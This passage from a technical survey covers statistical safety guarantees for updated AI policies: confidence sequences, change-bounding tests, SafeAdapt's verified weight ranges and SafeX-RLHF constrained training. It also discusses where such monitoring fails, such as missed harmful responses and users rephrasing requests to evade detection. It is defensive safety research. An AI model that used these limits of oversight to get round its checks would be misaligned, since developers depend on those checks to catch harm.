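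A confidence sequence for one policy gives no guarantee about the next. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes this point about thresholds calibrated for a model that the developer later replaces, and *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes it about models that reinforcement learning keeps updating. A developer can start a new sequence for each policy and give the t-th policy's sequence a failure probability of δ/(t(t+1)). All the bounds then hold simultaneously, for every policy and at every sample size, with probability at least 1 − δ.

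*Certified Adaptive Refresh* also provides an alarm that keeps working when the model changes. Its guarantee limits false alarms, so an alarm is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of an alarm does not prove that the system is safe.

Usama and Qadir use confidence sequences to test whether a model's decisions have changed instead of whether they are harmful, so the test needs no labels. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update should affect. After training, the test compares the old and new models on other inputs and bounds how often their decisions differ. If the old model's harm rate on those inputs was at most 0.1% and the new model decides differently on at most 5% of them, the new harm rate is at most 5.1%.

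The 5% limit is loose, and the permitted changes add up over successive updates. Ordinary updates also change many decisions outside the declared inputs. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly answering multiple-choice questions, only 7–36% of the decisions that typical narrow updates changed were on the declared inputs. Training the new model to imitate the old one on unlabelled prompts brought many updates within the 5% limit. The test failed on open-ended chat, where processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model had not been updated.

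### Why rare catastrophes stay out of reach

To show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million responses with no harmful ones. The hundredth update would need about 12 million, because it gets a smaller share of the total allowed chance of error. Even with a harm rate below one in a million, a service with a billion responses a day could produce up to 1,000 harmful ones daily.

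Automatic scoring makes it easier to check large numbers of responses but adds errors. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 3 million harmless responses produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. Harmful responses that the classifier misses are worse, because the test counts them as safe. Some harms also don't appear in a single response, such as the damage a flaw in code causes months later.

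The samples must also come from the same population of requests that the policy will receive after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may weaken if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. Drifting preferences cause a similar problem when harm is defined by people's judgements.

### SafeAdapt: updates that stay inside a safe region

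Another way to avoid endless testing is to prove in advance that every permitted update is safe. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for small reinforcement-learning problems.

1. List every state in which some action could lead directly to danger, along with the safe actions in that state.
2. Starting from a safe policy, find a range for each of the network's weights such that any combination of weights within the ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state.
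3. Train on a new task. After each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

The method verifies the ranges by calculating limits on the network's outputs over all permitted weights at once. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe action, the method requires the safe actions to have a combined probability above 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so the most probable action is safe.

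Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. The table shows how the agents behaved on the original map after learning the new one, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Safe journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% |
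| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned the new task perfectly. Elastic weight consolidation only discourages changes to important weights, so a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. SafeAdapt forbids changes outside the ranges proved safe, and its guarantee has no failure probability that accumulates over updates.

The proof requires a finite set of states and actions, a safe action in every dangerous state, an initial policy that is safe by the required margin, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. It also requires a correct list of unsafe actions. It guarantees safety only on the original task, so the agent may still be unsafe on the new one.

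Language models meet almost none of these conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody can list the safe responses to each. Developers also usually sample responses at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper, so the permitted ranges for a large model might be too small for useful learning.

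### SafeX-RLHF: safety during training

A test before release does not protect the people who see responses during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore require every policy that runs during training to meet the safety constraints. They call this requirement SafeX-RLHF. Each constraint sets a minimum for the policy's average harmlessness. Their algorithm uses no reward model and repeats three steps.

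1. Ask people whether the current policy's responses are acceptable. Use their answers to estimate how far the policy is above each minimum, then subtract an allowance for sampling error.
2. Run slightly altered copies of the policy and ask people to compare their responses with the current policy's. The comparisons show which changes to the weights would improve helpfulness or harmlessness.
3. Update the weights using a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches a minimum. Keep the step small enough that it uses up at most half the remaining margin.

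The probability that every policy, including the altered copies, meets the constraints over T updates is at least 1 − Tδ. For a total failure probability of 5% over 2,000 updates, δ must be 0.000025.

The guarantee requires a starting policy that meets every constraint by a known margin. People's judgements must depend on helpfulness and harmlessness through a known formula, such as Bradley-Terry, and small changes in the weights must have only limited effects on the policy. Near the edge of the safe region, some change to the weights must improve every nearly violated constraint at once. None of these conditions is easy to verify for a large model, and assuming a known formula brings back the problem of misspecified preferences.

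Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that meets the constraints only on average over training. In an artificial six-state problem, about two-thirds of the other algorithm's policies violated a constraint, while none of their own did. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, using existing reward and cost models to simulate human judges.

| Method | Policies estimated to violate the constraint | Final helpfulness |
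|---|---|---|
| Constraint met on average | 43.5% | 2.94 |
| SafeX-RLHF | 0% | 2.74 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so the safer method achieved a bit under two-thirds of the improvement. The experiment trained only eight parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged, yet a full run of 300 updates used about 157 million simulated judgements. The theoretical number of judgements includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies that term by 32.

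### How a posterior can help

A posterior can make safety tests more efficient without being part of the proof, most directly by helping to propose candidates. Thomas and colleagues note that any learning algorithm can supply the policy for their test, so a developer could train the policy with a pessimistic Bayesian reward model. More candidates pass if the posterior is good. A wrong posterior leads to more failed tests, which waste labels and use up shares of the error budget, but the chance of a false pass stays within that budget.

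Developers can also use the posterior to choose which comparisons to collect before the test. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri and Jain (2025) sample reward functions from a posterior to decide which behaviours people should compare. Their theorem bounds the final policy's expected shortfall in reward, averaged over the prior. Establishing that the policy is safe would still require a separate test on fresh prompts.

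Choosing test prompts takes more care. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts asked about drug doses, 10% of the responses to them were harmful, and all other responses were harmless. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses. If the posterior shows uncertainty about doses, the developer can draw half the sample from dose questions and expect about 50 harmful responses. To estimate the overall harm rate, the developer then weights each group's harm rate by its true share of the population, 1% for dose questions and 99% for the rest. This estimate is unbiased even if the posterior led the developer to oversample the wrong topic.

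But targeted testing is better at finding failures than at proving their absence. With 50 harmful responses among the 500 dose questions and none among the other 500, a 95% bound on the overall harm rate is about 0.86%. A random sample of 1,000 with one harmful response gives a bound of 0.47%, because it includes nearly twice as many ordinary prompts. The developer might therefore use targeted prompts to reject bad candidates early and a random sample for the final test.

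Prior knowledge can even enter the bound safely. Usama and Qadir build their confidence sequence from the ratio

average likelihood of the data over the prior / likelihood of the data if the rate is p

If p is the true rate, Ville's inequality applies to this ratio as it did in the proof of the oracle bound, so the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore rule out every rate whose ratio has reached 20. The prior here is over a single number, the harm rate, instead of theories about the world. It does not need to be accurate, but the developer must choose it before seeing the test data.

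In an earlier example, a developer counted 7,000 harmless responses from the previous policy as prior evidence about the new one. The table compares three 95% upper limits after 3,000 new responses.

| Method | No harmful responses | 30 harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Credible interval with the informed prior | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Confidence sequence with the informed prior | 0.11% | 3.4% |
| Confidence sequence with a uniform prior | 0.37% | 1.9% |

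The informed prior makes the confidence sequence much tighter when the new policy is as good as the old one. If 1% of the new responses are harmful, the same prior makes the sequence looser, but the 95% guarantee still holds. The credible interval has no such guarantee, and in this case it lies below 0.4%, missing the true harm rate of 1%.
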